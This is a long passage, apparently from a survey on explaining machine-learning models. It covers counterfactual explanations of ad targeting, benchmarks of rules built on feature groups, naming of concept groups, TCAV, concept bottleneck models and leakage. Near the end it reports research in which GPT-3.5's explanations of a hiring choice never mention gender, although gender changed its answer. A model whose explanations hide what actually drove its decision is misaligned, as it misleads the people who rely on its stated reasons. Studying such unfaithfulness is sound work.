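The counterfactuals are stable only while the model stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined which feature ranked as more important in each of 435 pairs. Sampling noise in SHAP made the order unstable in 4% to 11% of pairs, but switching between 20 trained neural networks made it unstable in 87%. The experiment didn't test counterfactuals, but they also depend on the model's weights, so the 34-year-old might well get a different list of pages if the firm retrained its model.

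### Preferring well-known pages

Short explanations can contain obscure pages. One user's first explanation consisted of "The Hollywood Gossip", which had 1,353 Likes, and a page in memory of lost loved ones, which had 2,248. To address this while keeping the real inputs, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest giving less popular pages a higher penalty and searching for the largest drop in score per unit of penalty. The same user's explanation then became "Pink Floyd", "Dancing With The Stars", "The Ellen DeGeneres Show" and "American Idol", each with more than 5,000 Likes.

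The new explanation has four pages instead of two but still meets all the conditions of the definition. The increase in length varies, and another user's explanation had two pages before and after the change.

Popularity helps an analyst who studies other people's explanations more than it helps users, who have liked every page in their own explanations and so probably recognise even the obscure ones. The costs also let the company choose among true explanations, and it could use them to hide embarrassing or sensitive pages.

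Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, argue that people who mainly like niche items may not relate to explanations based on popular ones. In their study of film and video game recommendations, they use a language model to describe each user's taste, then delete the items that fit the description least before searching for a counterfactual.

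This brought the explanations somewhat closer to users' tastes in popularity, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. It also raised the share of film recommendations without any explanation from 15% to 21%. Some of the deleted films were needed to change the recommendation, so an explanation that suits the user's self-image can leave out what the model used.

### When the list gets too long

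None of these studies tested whether people understand the explanations. Martens and Provost say they did not rigorously study the insight their explanations provide. Fernández-Loría and colleagues assume that the features make sense to users, and note that this assumption fails if features are "too low level" or disguised for privacy. Their measurements show that explanations built from individual pages can be short, quick to compute and exactly true of the model, but they don't show that a user who reads "Neil Young" learns anything useful about why the ad appeared.

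The lists are not always short, either. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) looked for the films that would have to be removed from a user's history to push a film recommender's top recommendation out of the top five. The explanations averaged 10 to 21 films, depending on the search method, and at most 7% had fewer than three. Hasami and Mansoury often needed just one or two films, but their explanations only had to replace the top recommendation with another film from the list. The length of an explanation therefore depends partly on how large a change it has to produce.

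Cahlik and colleagues turned the long lists into categories. They gave a language model the genres and release years of the removed films, along with a sample from the rest of the user's history, and asked for a short summary. They then used a classifier trained on human judgments to measure what share of the removed films fitted the summary. On average, 29% to 43% fitted, and further training of the language model raised this to 32% to 52%.

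A summary can also be too broad. In one case, "Comedy and drama films from 1990s" matched 53% of the removed films but also about 45% of the other films the user had watched, so it described the user's general taste almost as well as it described the reason for the recommendation. In another case, "Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" did better, matching 50% of the removed films and only about 10% of the others.

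*Why This, Not That?* (2026) includes an example of how explaining a recommendation by genre can mislead. For an invented user, a recommender ranked the science-fiction horror film "Alien" above the historical epic "Braveheart". Removing "Halloween", "Forbidden Planet" and "Brazil" from the user's history reversed the order. "Apollo 13", "Mission to Mars" and "War of the Worlds" were also in the history but mattered much less, a difference that the natural summary, "because you like science fiction", would leave out.

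Some newer systems compress a person's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models use as input, which makes it harder to start an explanation from single items. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits such embeddings into patterns of behaviour. A language model names each pattern based on the histories of users who show it strongly and users who don't. The Amazon team first tested the method on 100,000 artificial shoppers built from 75 known patterns, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and recovered most of the patterns.

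The labels let an advertiser search for an audience in plain language. They are less reliable as explanations of why a particular ad was chosen, because the model that chooses the ad may not use the part of the embedding that the labels describe.

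## Benchmarks: rules built on categories against rules built on individual features

Categories describe a model well when the sites inside each category affect its decisions in the same way, and how often that happens has to be tested on real data. Ramon and colleagues compared rules built on individual features with rules built on metafeatures, using nine data sets. For each data set, they trained a model on the individual features and then fitted short sets of if-then rules of both kinds to its decisions.

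### How the method builds groups and rules

The team wants metafeatures that are few, common, informative about the model's decisions and easy to understand. It uses the fidelity of the finished rules to test whether the metafeatures are informative, and assumes that people can understand them.

The method starts by training a model on individual features and recording its decision for every case. An algorithm called non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for groups. It takes the table of people and pages, X, and searches for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

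X ≈ L × R

L has a row for each person and a column for each group, and R has a row for each group and a column for each page. All their entries are zero or positive, so belonging to a group can only add to a person's expected Likes. The Facebook data in the benchmark cover 6,733 people in Flanders and 5,357 pages, so X has 36 million cells. With 70 groups, L and R together contain only about 850,000 numbers. Their product can come close to X only if pages that the same people like end up in the same group.

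A page usually has weight in several groups, and the method assigns it to the group where its weight is largest. If IKEA's page had a weight of 0.8 in a furniture group and 0.5 in a recipe group, it would count only as furniture. The method then calculates what share of each person's Likes falls in each group, such as 12% in furniture. Without these steps, a rule would have to use a raw value in L, such as "above 0.3", which has no unit and would be hard for a reader to interpret.

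The algorithm groups pages by which people liked them, without using the model's decisions, so a group can still contain pages that push the model in opposite directions. The decisions affect only the number of groups. The team tried numbers from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one that gave the highest fidelity on a separate set of cases.

In the last step, a decision-tree algorithm called CART learns to predict the model's decisions from these shares. It splits the cases in two by the feature and threshold that leave the two parts least mixed, then splits each part the same way, for up to five levels of splits and at most 32 rules. CART measures how mixed a part is with the Gini index, which for a yes-or-no decision is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes".

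An invented example shows why rare features make weak rules. Suppose a model classifies 300 of 1,000 people as women, which gives an index of 0.42. Twenty people like a certain page, and the model classifies all of them as women. Splitting on that page only lowers the average index to 0.40. Another 400 people have a high share of Likes in some group, and the model classifies 240 of them as women. Splitting on the group lowers the index to 0.30, which is six times the reduction. The group does this even though it is a much less reliable sign for any one person.

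### Three explanations of one model

Ramon and colleagues show what the rules look like for a logistic regression that predicts gender from Facebook Likes. Each row gives one rule from a larger set:

| Features in the rules | The model tends to predict "female" if a person... |
|---|---|
| Individual pages | likes the magazine *Flair*, Lou Reed, and Angus and Julia Stone |
| Hand-made categories | has more than 2% of Likes in "Fashion" and more than 2% in "Food" |
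| Data-driven groups | has less than 2% of Likes in "Female media", less than 6% in "Cooking" and more than 11% in "Interior Design" |

The rule about pages is easy to check but applies only to people who like all three. The last rule covers more people, but a user who saw it alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that an interest in women's magazines makes the model less likely to predict "female". The rule is one branch of a tree, and people with more than 2% in "Female media" follow a different branch.

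### Results on nine data sets

Seven of the data sets record behaviour, such as films watched or supermarket products bought, and two consist of text. The models predict gender in five of the nine. In the other four, they predict a shopper's age, the popularity of a photograph on Flickr, the sentiment of tweets about airlines, or whether a news post is about atheism.

The table shows results for logistic regression. The last column is the approximate fidelity of a single rule that always gives the more common answer. It follows from the class shares because the team set each model's threshold so that the model predicts the positive class about as often as that class occurs in the training data.

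| Data set | Individual features | Data-driven groups | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100 | 72.43% | 75.29% | 71% |
| MovieLens 1M | 75.53% | 78.92% | 72% |
| Airline tweets | 90.53% | 90.79% | 84% |
| Facebook | 75.08% | 81.73% | 68% |
| Yahoo Movies | 77.32% | 80.41% | 71% |
| Ta-Feng supermarket | 68.72% | 69.39% | 55% |
| 20news | 96.38% | 96.11% | 96% |
| Libimseti | 77.18% | 94.52% | 55% |
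| Flickr | 63.23% | 83.69% | 63% |

Rules built on groups of features had higher fidelity than rules built on individual features on eight of the nine data sets. The average difference across all nine was 6.05 percentage points and was statistically significant. When the team repeated the test with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the group-based rules had higher fidelity on all nine, by 5.84 points on average.

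The gains were uneven across datasets, which the average does not show. Flickr and Libimseti accounted for about 70% of the total gain for logistic regression, and the median gain was only 3.1 points. On the airline tweets and the supermarket data, the gain was less than one point.

The comparison with the last column is more informative than the raw percentages. On Facebook, rules about individual pages beat the trivial rule by about 7.5 points and rules about groups of pages beat it by about 14, so grouping nearly doubled the margin. On Flickr, the rules built on individual features were no better than always answering "unpopular".

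A second measure, f-fidelity, confirms this. It combines the share of the rules' positive answers that match the model's with the share of the model's positive answers that the rules find. A rule set that never predicts "popular" gets zero. On Flickr, rules with individual features scored 0.84% and rules with groups scored 78.09%.

These results apply to short explanations. When the team let the Flickr trees grow far beyond five levels, the fidelity of rules built on individual features also rose, but such trees have too many rules for anyone to read.

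Ramon and colleagues think groups help because the best group sorts the cases much better than the best single feature. Across the nine data sets, the ratio of the best group's reduction in the Gini index to the best single feature's had a correlation of 0.81 with the gain in fidelity. This fits the invented example above, but nine data sets, two of them with very large gains, are weak evidence for a correlation.

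### Two data sets that need a closer look

On 20news, where individual words did slightly better, only about 4% of posts are about atheism. Always answering "not atheism" therefore gives a fidelity of about 96%, and neither set of rules does much better. F-fidelity was low for both, at 32.68% for words and 27.67% for groups. With random forests, groups did slightly better on both measures, so this exception is not evidence that words are better for explaining text models.

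The Libimseti data contain ratings that users of a Czech social network gave to other people's profiles, and the model predicts the users' gender. The model was right about 82.71% of users. Short rules about individual profiles were right about 94.38%, which is strange because an algorithm had fitted them to imitate the model. Ramon and colleagues conclude that this problem does not need a complex model, since a small tree works better. Following Rudin's advice to use a simple model from the start would not reduce accuracy here.

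The published Libimseti figures also can't all be correct. For comparison, the team formed groups with a second algorithm, singular value decomposition, which allows negative weights. The reported accuracy of the resulting rules is 99.63%, and their reported fidelity is 93.12%. But if the rules classify 99.63% of users correctly and the model classifies 82.71% correctly, the two must disagree on at least 16.9% of users, so fidelity can't exceed 83.1%. Ignoring this data set is safer. The average gain from data-driven groups is then 4.6 points, and Ramon and colleagues found that the difference was still significant.

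### Hand-made categories

The team had hand-made categories for only two data sets, but the results on those two matter most for advertising, where explanations usually refer to categories that people drew up by topic.

| Features in the rules | Facebook | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pages or films | 75.08% | 75.53% |
| Hand-made categories | 77.66% | 71.47% |
| Data-driven groups | 81.73% | 78.92% |

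On Facebook, 50 hand-made categories did better than individual pages and worse than data-driven groups. On MovieLens 1M, 18 hand-made categories did worse than individual films. Their fidelity of 71.47% is about what predicting "male" for every user would give, so the categories explained almost nothing about the model. With random forests, hand-made categories again did better than pages on Facebook (78.91% against 77.29%) and worse than films on MovieLens 1M (72.35% against 78.05%).

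Ten data-driven groups worked better than either alternative on the film data, so grouping itself was not the problem. This is probably because people categorise films by content, whereas the factorisation groups them by audience. If a category contains films that mostly men watch and films that mostly women watch, their effects on a gender prediction cancel out. Website categories based on content could fail in the same way.

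The comparison somewhat favours the data-driven groups, because Ramon and colleagues could choose the number of groups to maximise fidelity, while the hand-made categories were fixed. The researchers still see a case for hand-made categories when a clear meaning is essential, provided that these categories also outperform the individual features, as they did on the Facebook data.

Groups can also do worse than individual features when the features are neither numerous nor rare. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied neural networks that score school essays. They tried to reproduce the networks' scores from 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length and vocabulary. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the scores that an explanation reproduces.

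Six hand-made groups of measures reached an R² of 0.33 to 0.57 across six networks, and clusters found by an algorithm reached 0.26 to 0.55. Factor analysis, which is closer to matrix factorisation, reached 0.43 to 0.86. A random forest that used the 61 measures individually reached 0.81 to 0.95, even though it was tested on essays outside its training data, which is harder.

However, the forest combined 100 trees of up to ten levels each, so it is no more readable than many of the models that people want to explain. The groups were used in simple linear formulas, which explains some of the gap. The clusters were also at a disadvantage because the algorithm put strongly correlated measures together even when the correlation was negative, and then averaged them, so opposite measures could cancel out.

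The essay result is compatible with the benchmark because nearly every essay has a value for sentence length, so grouping had no sparsity to reduce. The journal version of the benchmark, *Can Metafeatures Help Improve Explanations of Prediction Models* (2024), likewise concludes that groups help most when the model's most important features are sparse.

### Stability and the number of groups

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes whenever someone repeats the procedure. To measure this, Ramon and colleagues drew ten random samples from the training data, fitted rules to each and compared the features in every pair of rule sets:

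stability = (features in both rule sets) / (features in at least one of them)

If one set uses fashion, food and sport, and another uses fashion, food and technology, they share two of four distinct features, or 50%. Data-driven groups need an extra step because the algorithm forms new groups for each sample. The team counted two groups as the same if the ratio of shared to total distinct features exceeded 0.5 among their 20 strongest features, which means they had to share at least 14.

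Groups were more stable than individual features on five data sets and less stable on four, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most stability scores were low. On the Facebook data, stability was 11.71% for pages, 18.81% for data-driven groups and 50.44% for hand-made categories. The model did not change between samples, so a person who asked for the rules twice could get largely different ones. When the team kept the data-driven groups fixed across samples, their stability rose to about the level of the hand-made categories.

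The number of groups has a large effect on these scores. On MovieLens 1M, with ten groups, stability was 75.18%. On the airline tweets, with 700 groups, it was 17.66%, compared with 33.13% for individual words. Part of the reason is that the MovieLens tree had four levels and could have up to 15 splits, but there were only ten groups to split on, so two trees would almost inevitably use many of the same ones.

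For most data sets, fidelity rose with the number of groups up to a point and then fell. Finer categories never lower the maximum fidelity possible in theory, but a tree with five levels can't use hundreds of narrow groups, and it starts to fit quirks of the training cases. No number was best in every case; on the same Facebook data, the team's procedure selected 70 groups for the logistic regression and 300 for the random forest. With 300 groups, stability fell to 5.44%, below the 13.38% for individual pages. Choosing the number for fidelity alone may therefore produce rules that change from one run to the next.

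### The model that learned a signature

The benchmark's most useful finding came from 20news, the data set where groups had slightly lower fidelity. One rule about individual words for the atheism model used "atheism", "atheists" and "morality", which all look like sensible evidence. The strongest words in one of the rules about groups were "queens", "bronx", "manhattan", "sank", "bob" and "beauchaine".

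These words come from the signature of Bob Beauchaine, who ended his posts with a quotation about the Bronx blowing up and Manhattan sinking. His posts made up 7.29% of those about atheism, and the model had learned to recognise him as well as the topic. Ramon and colleagues found this much harder to see in the rules built on individual words, probably because each word of the signature carries only part of the effect. The factorisation grouped the words because they always occur together.

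They recommend checking a model with both groups and individual features. This example also shows that an explanation's usefulness depends on more than fidelity, because the rules with slightly lower fidelity exposed a serious fault that the others obscured.

### Naming the groups

The algorithm that found Beauchaine's signature produced only a list of words, and a person had to recognise it as a signature. Anyone who labelled the group "New York" would have missed the fault.

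Ramon and colleagues named each group after looking at its 20 strongest features, and some of the names fit poorly. The strongest pages in "Cooking" include a zoo, a radio station and a job site. "Female media" includes the Belgian national football team. In the film data, "Drama" includes *A Goofy Movie* and *Muppet Treasure Island*. IKEA's page is among the 20 strongest in both "Cooking" and "Interior Design", but the method counts each page in only one group. At least one of those two names is therefore based partly on a page that isn't counted in its group.

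The worst case is a 20news group called "Morality". Its strongest words include "moral" and "objective", but also "operating", "memory", "ram" and "ntfs", a computer file system. The word "system" probably connects them, since people write about both moral systems and operating systems. If an explanation used only the group's name, readers would not know that posts about computers also score high on "Morality".

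Language models now do much of this naming. The recommender *FIRE (2025)*, for example, sorts what viewers and diners care about into clusters. It gives a language model five phrases from each cluster, even less to go on than 20 pages, and asks for a short, descriptive name.

The choice of examples matters as much as their number. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that the titles of highly cited papers can produce unreliable labels, because those papers are often untypical of their cluster. Phrases that distinguish a cluster from the others worked better. The same probably applies to websites, since a group's most popular site may be a general shop such as eBay, which is a poor guide to what the other sites have in common. The language model's labels were easier to read than lists of keywords and about as good at identifying the right cluster,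 but the manual check covered only one language model and papers from a single discipline.

A fluent name can also make a meaningless group look meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds a library of concepts and names them with a language model, warns about groups whose members occur together because they share wording rather than meaning. "Morality" is such a group. A second language model given the same evidence may also approve the name, so the paper sets two conditions that involve people. People must be able to recover a meaning from the words most typical of a concept, and the language model's name must fit at least as well as names that people come up with independently.

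Another way to test a group is to see whether people can use it. In *ProxAnn* (2025), Hoyle and Boyd-Graber had people read some of the texts in a group, work out a category and decide which other texts belong to it. Someone who read posts about ethics and concluded "morality" would reject a post about computer memory, which would reveal that the group mixes unrelated topics. The best language models' results on this task were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator's, which makes the test cheap enough to run on hundreds of groups.

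Language models can also repair groups before naming them. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), a language model summarises each cluster of social media posts. If typical posts don't support the summary, the method flags the cluster as incoherent and may remove it. Human annotators agreed with the assigned themes for about 90% of 500 Bluesky posts, a better result than older topic models achieved.

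Removing incoherent groups makes sense for summarising what people post about but is risky for explaining a model, because the model still uses the features in a deleted group. Such a filter might well have removed the Beauchaine group, whose strongest words also include "could", "find" and "said", and the fault would have stayed hidden.

There is some evidence that groups improve when people help to form them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared several methods for sorting documents, using known categories as the standard. A method in which people supervised the creation of topics scored best overall. A method that used a language model to summarise and merge the documents lost information, although its topics still looked reasonable and appealing. Readers therefore can't tell from the topics alone whether important information was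 lost.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets people group the words of a single text and shows them how well each grouping matches the language model's behaviour. In one example, the model advised against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer dislikes raw meat. Attributing the decision to whole sentences gave a fidelity score of 0.77. Separating out phrases such as "signature and only dish" raised it to 0.96. When four judges compared explanations, they preferred the human groupings 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for two automatic methods. The study was small, with only ten people creating the groups, and nobody could group 50,000 websites by hand for each decision.

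Most of these tests check whether a name fits its group or whether a group fits a set of documents, not whether the group matters to the model being explained. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) comes closer to checking this for language models that judge texts. It collects explanations of single decisions, each listing the concepts that counted for and against the decision, then merges and verifies them to describe the judge as a whole. Keeping supporting and opposing concepts separate stops them from cancelling out and making an important category look irrelevant.

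The problem is smaller when the groups are part of the model itself. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) used matrix factorisation to build a recommender whose predictions come directly from a set of user types. A language model then put those types into words, and 326 participants rated the explanations for transparency, effectiveness, persuasion, trust and satisfaction. These ratings measure how people perceive the explanations. A separate check is needed to see whether the wording matches the user types, and it is possible here because the types and their weights can be inspected.

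## Tests on neural networks: do named concepts reflect what the model uses?

A website category such as "fashion" has a list of member sites, but a concept in an image or text has no fixed list of pixels or words. Stripes can appear anywhere in a picture and in any colour, and a text can show that someone is poor without using the word. The patches that LIME uses have fixed pixels but no names. Researchers who want to explain a neural network with named concepts therefore look for those concepts in the activity of its artificial neurons, or rewrite the input so that only the concept changes.

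As with website categories, a name can describe the inputs well even if the model doesn't use the feature it names. A classifier might recognise zebras by their stripes or by the dry grass around them, and "striped" would describe the photos equally well in both cases.

### Directions inside the network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst takes four steps:

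1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers for each photo.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped photos.
4. For each zebra photo, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

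The formula for the last step is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for photo x, h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and ∇h lists how fast that score rises with each neuron's activity. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with ∇h = (0.5, −0.2) and v = (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive:

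TCAV score = (zebra photos with S > 0) / (all zebra photos)

If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo gets the maximum score of 1.

Even random photos produce a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a false result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras in one layer. In the layers that passed the check, "striped" ranked highest. The researchers also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

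Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without words, where a network that relied on the words would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the word for cucumbers. The team also showed 50 people heat maps of the pixels that mattered. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

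### The photos that define a concept

The vector for "striped" depends on which striped photos the analyst collects. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much this matters. They kept the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, and changed only the collection of labelled photos used to explain it. One of their methods fitted a simple linear model that predicted the network's output from the objects in each photo. These were the objects with the largest weights:

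| Scene | Explanation from the ADE20k photos | Explanation from the Pascal photos |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Another method, which names single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which of the two collections it used. It labeled one neuron a "pool table" detector with one collection and a "horse" detector with the other.

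Concept activation vectors were no more stable. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet most of these vectors detected their concept well in their own collection. So a vector that detects dogs accurately may not be the direction the network uses for dogs, if it uses one at all.

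Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of the ADE20k photos. The researchers recommend using example photos that resemble the network's training data. In advertising, the equivalent mistake would be to explain a model of Belgian users with site groups derived from American browsing.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale from 0% to 100% that adjusts for how common each class or concept is, the network's median score for scenes was 37.5%, while simple models trained to detect the concepts had a median of 7.6%. For example, the network scored 43.3% on "bathroom", and the concepts in its explanation scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

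Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation is suspect when it names a concept that the network recognises less reliably than the class being explained. For example, they argue that a network can hardly identify bathrooms by their toilets if it recognises toilets less reliably than bathrooms. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because a network can combine several unreliable signals into a reliable answer, as a doctor does with symptoms.

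### Building the concepts into the network

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with finding concepts after training. Even if an analyst finds a combination of neurons that tracks "narrow joint space" in an x-ray, nobody knows how to change that concept alone inside the network, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the diagnosis.

Their alternative forces the network to predict the concepts first and make its decision from them alone:

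prediction = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, uses only those scores. Koh and colleagues built such models for 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and for 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On a four-level scale of arthritis severity, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. A user can also correct a concept score and see how the prediction changes. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error on the arthritis task from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

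An explanation that uses these concepts can still be true to the model only if the concept scores mean what their names say.

### Leakage

Concept scores are usually decimals rather than a plain yes or no, and the decimals can carry extra information. Suppose a network gives herons a score of about 0.91 for "long beak" and storks about 0.95. Both birds have long beaks, but the second part of the network can still tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 0.93. The explanation would name the long beak, although the deciding information was something else, perhaps the beak's colour. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that this problem, called concept leakage, undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of correcting them.

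Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by giving the x-ray model only one concept at a time. Predicting arthritis from the true value of a single concept gave typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Networks whose two parts were trained together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 with the same single concept, only slightly worse than 0.42 with all ten. One clinical finding can't contain almost as much information as ten, so the network's score for it must have included information beyond the finding it was named after.

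When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two parts separately, the advantage over the true values mostly disappeared. Separate training therefore looked like a solution, because it doesn't reward the first part for passing on anything except the concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a network's concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. If the scores had contained only those concepts, a second network given just the two scores would have identified digits as odd or even correctly 50% of the time, but it did so 69% of the time. The scores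 reflect how much a digit looks like a 4 or a 5, which differs between digits.

In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues trained all parts of a bottleneck model together on an artificial task. The answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. If exactly one of those two facts is true, the third decides the answer. Given only the true values of the two concepts, a model could rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time because its scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the third fact.

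*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to the use of soft scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no may not prevent it, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. Twenty such concepts have over a million possible combinations, enough to give almost every image a different one.

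Researchers now measure leakage with information theory. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the network's score for it and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses this idea to define two scores, one for extra information about the answer and one for extra information about other concepts.

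A low leakage score can be misleading, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four types of model. Three types scored between 0.05 and 0.11 for extra information about the answer, and the fourth scored only 0.002. But the fourth type's score is low because the model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to contain extra information.

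### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

Koh's method needs people to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. In many newer methods, a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model, which links images to text, checks which images contain them. Researchers often judge the resulting model by its accuracy, but several experiments in 2026 showed that accuracy is almost useless for judging whether the concepts are real.

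Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in one common design with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a test with 100 classes.

The reason is simple algebra. These models compute each concept score as a weighted sum of the network's features, and then compute the answer as a weighted sum of concept scores:

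answer = W₂ × (W₁ × features) = W × features

Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one. If there are enough concepts, training can produce a W₂ that undoes W₁, in which case the names of the concepts between them make no difference to the model's output.

Tapli and colleagues broke this equivalence by adding a nonlinear step to the part that computes the concepts. Accuracy with random words then fell by roughly 25 percentage points, which is an improvement. But the model had reached 85% with sensible concepts, which implies that random words still gave about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The team says these models need further testing for leakage.

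The labelling process can also reveal an image's class. In one popular method, the labelling program looks for each concept only in images of the classes that concept belongs to. If it looks for "long beak" only in photos of herons and storks, a positive label also shows that the bird is a heron or a stork. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all of this method's concept names with random text and gave examples where the model still found the right class from just one or two "concepts".

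*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The team used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. Each model first learned its final step, which predicts one of the 36 classes from the concept scores. The team then replaced that step with the correct rule, which classifies an object with high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" as a red striped square. If each score measures the concept it is named after, this shouldn't reduce accuracy.

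| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy with its own final step | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from the model CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the model DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from the model Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

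Guessing would give about 3%. A test of accuracy alone would have rated all six models as excellent.

Random errors did little harm because they average out during training, unlike systematic errors such as labelling every stretch of water "boat". Similarly, scattered mistakes in website categories should matter less than classifying every cookery site as fashion. The 4% probably overstates the problem for ordinary photos, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and performed poorly on geometric shapes on a white background.

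The second row of the table supports Ramaswamy's warning about example photos. Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a practical check, in which an analyst trains a classifier to tell the example images from the images in the real task. The more easily the classifier separates them, the worse the concepts are likely to transfer. The two quantities had a correlation above 0.9, and the check needs no concept labels for the real task.

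### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find candidate concepts in a network's activity instead of starting from a list of names. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activity from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern, called a feature, still needs a name. Like the matrix factorisation that grouped Facebook pages, this method finds patterns that add up to the data without checking which of them affect the decision. Tapli and colleagues describe a version for images that names each feature after the text whose CLIP representation is most similar to it.

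The features can miss information that matters to a decision. Tapli and colleagues argue that concepts taken directly from visual content can't capture context or abstract relations, though they don't test this claim. The activity rebuilt from the features never exactly matches the original, and a decision may depend on the missing part. Single features can also be too narrow to mean much alone, as in the work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Even when a feature is well named, the claim that the model uses it is a hypothesis, and an analyst still has to switch the feature off and see whether the decision changes.

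### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in words, usually by referring to concepts such as "the candidate's experience" rather than to single words in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the concepts in these explanations are the ones that affect the answers.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

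To do this systematically, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept replaced or removed. They collect 50 responses to each version and measure how much the answers change:

effect of a concept = average over its alternative values of Σ P′(a) × ln[P′(a) / P(a)]

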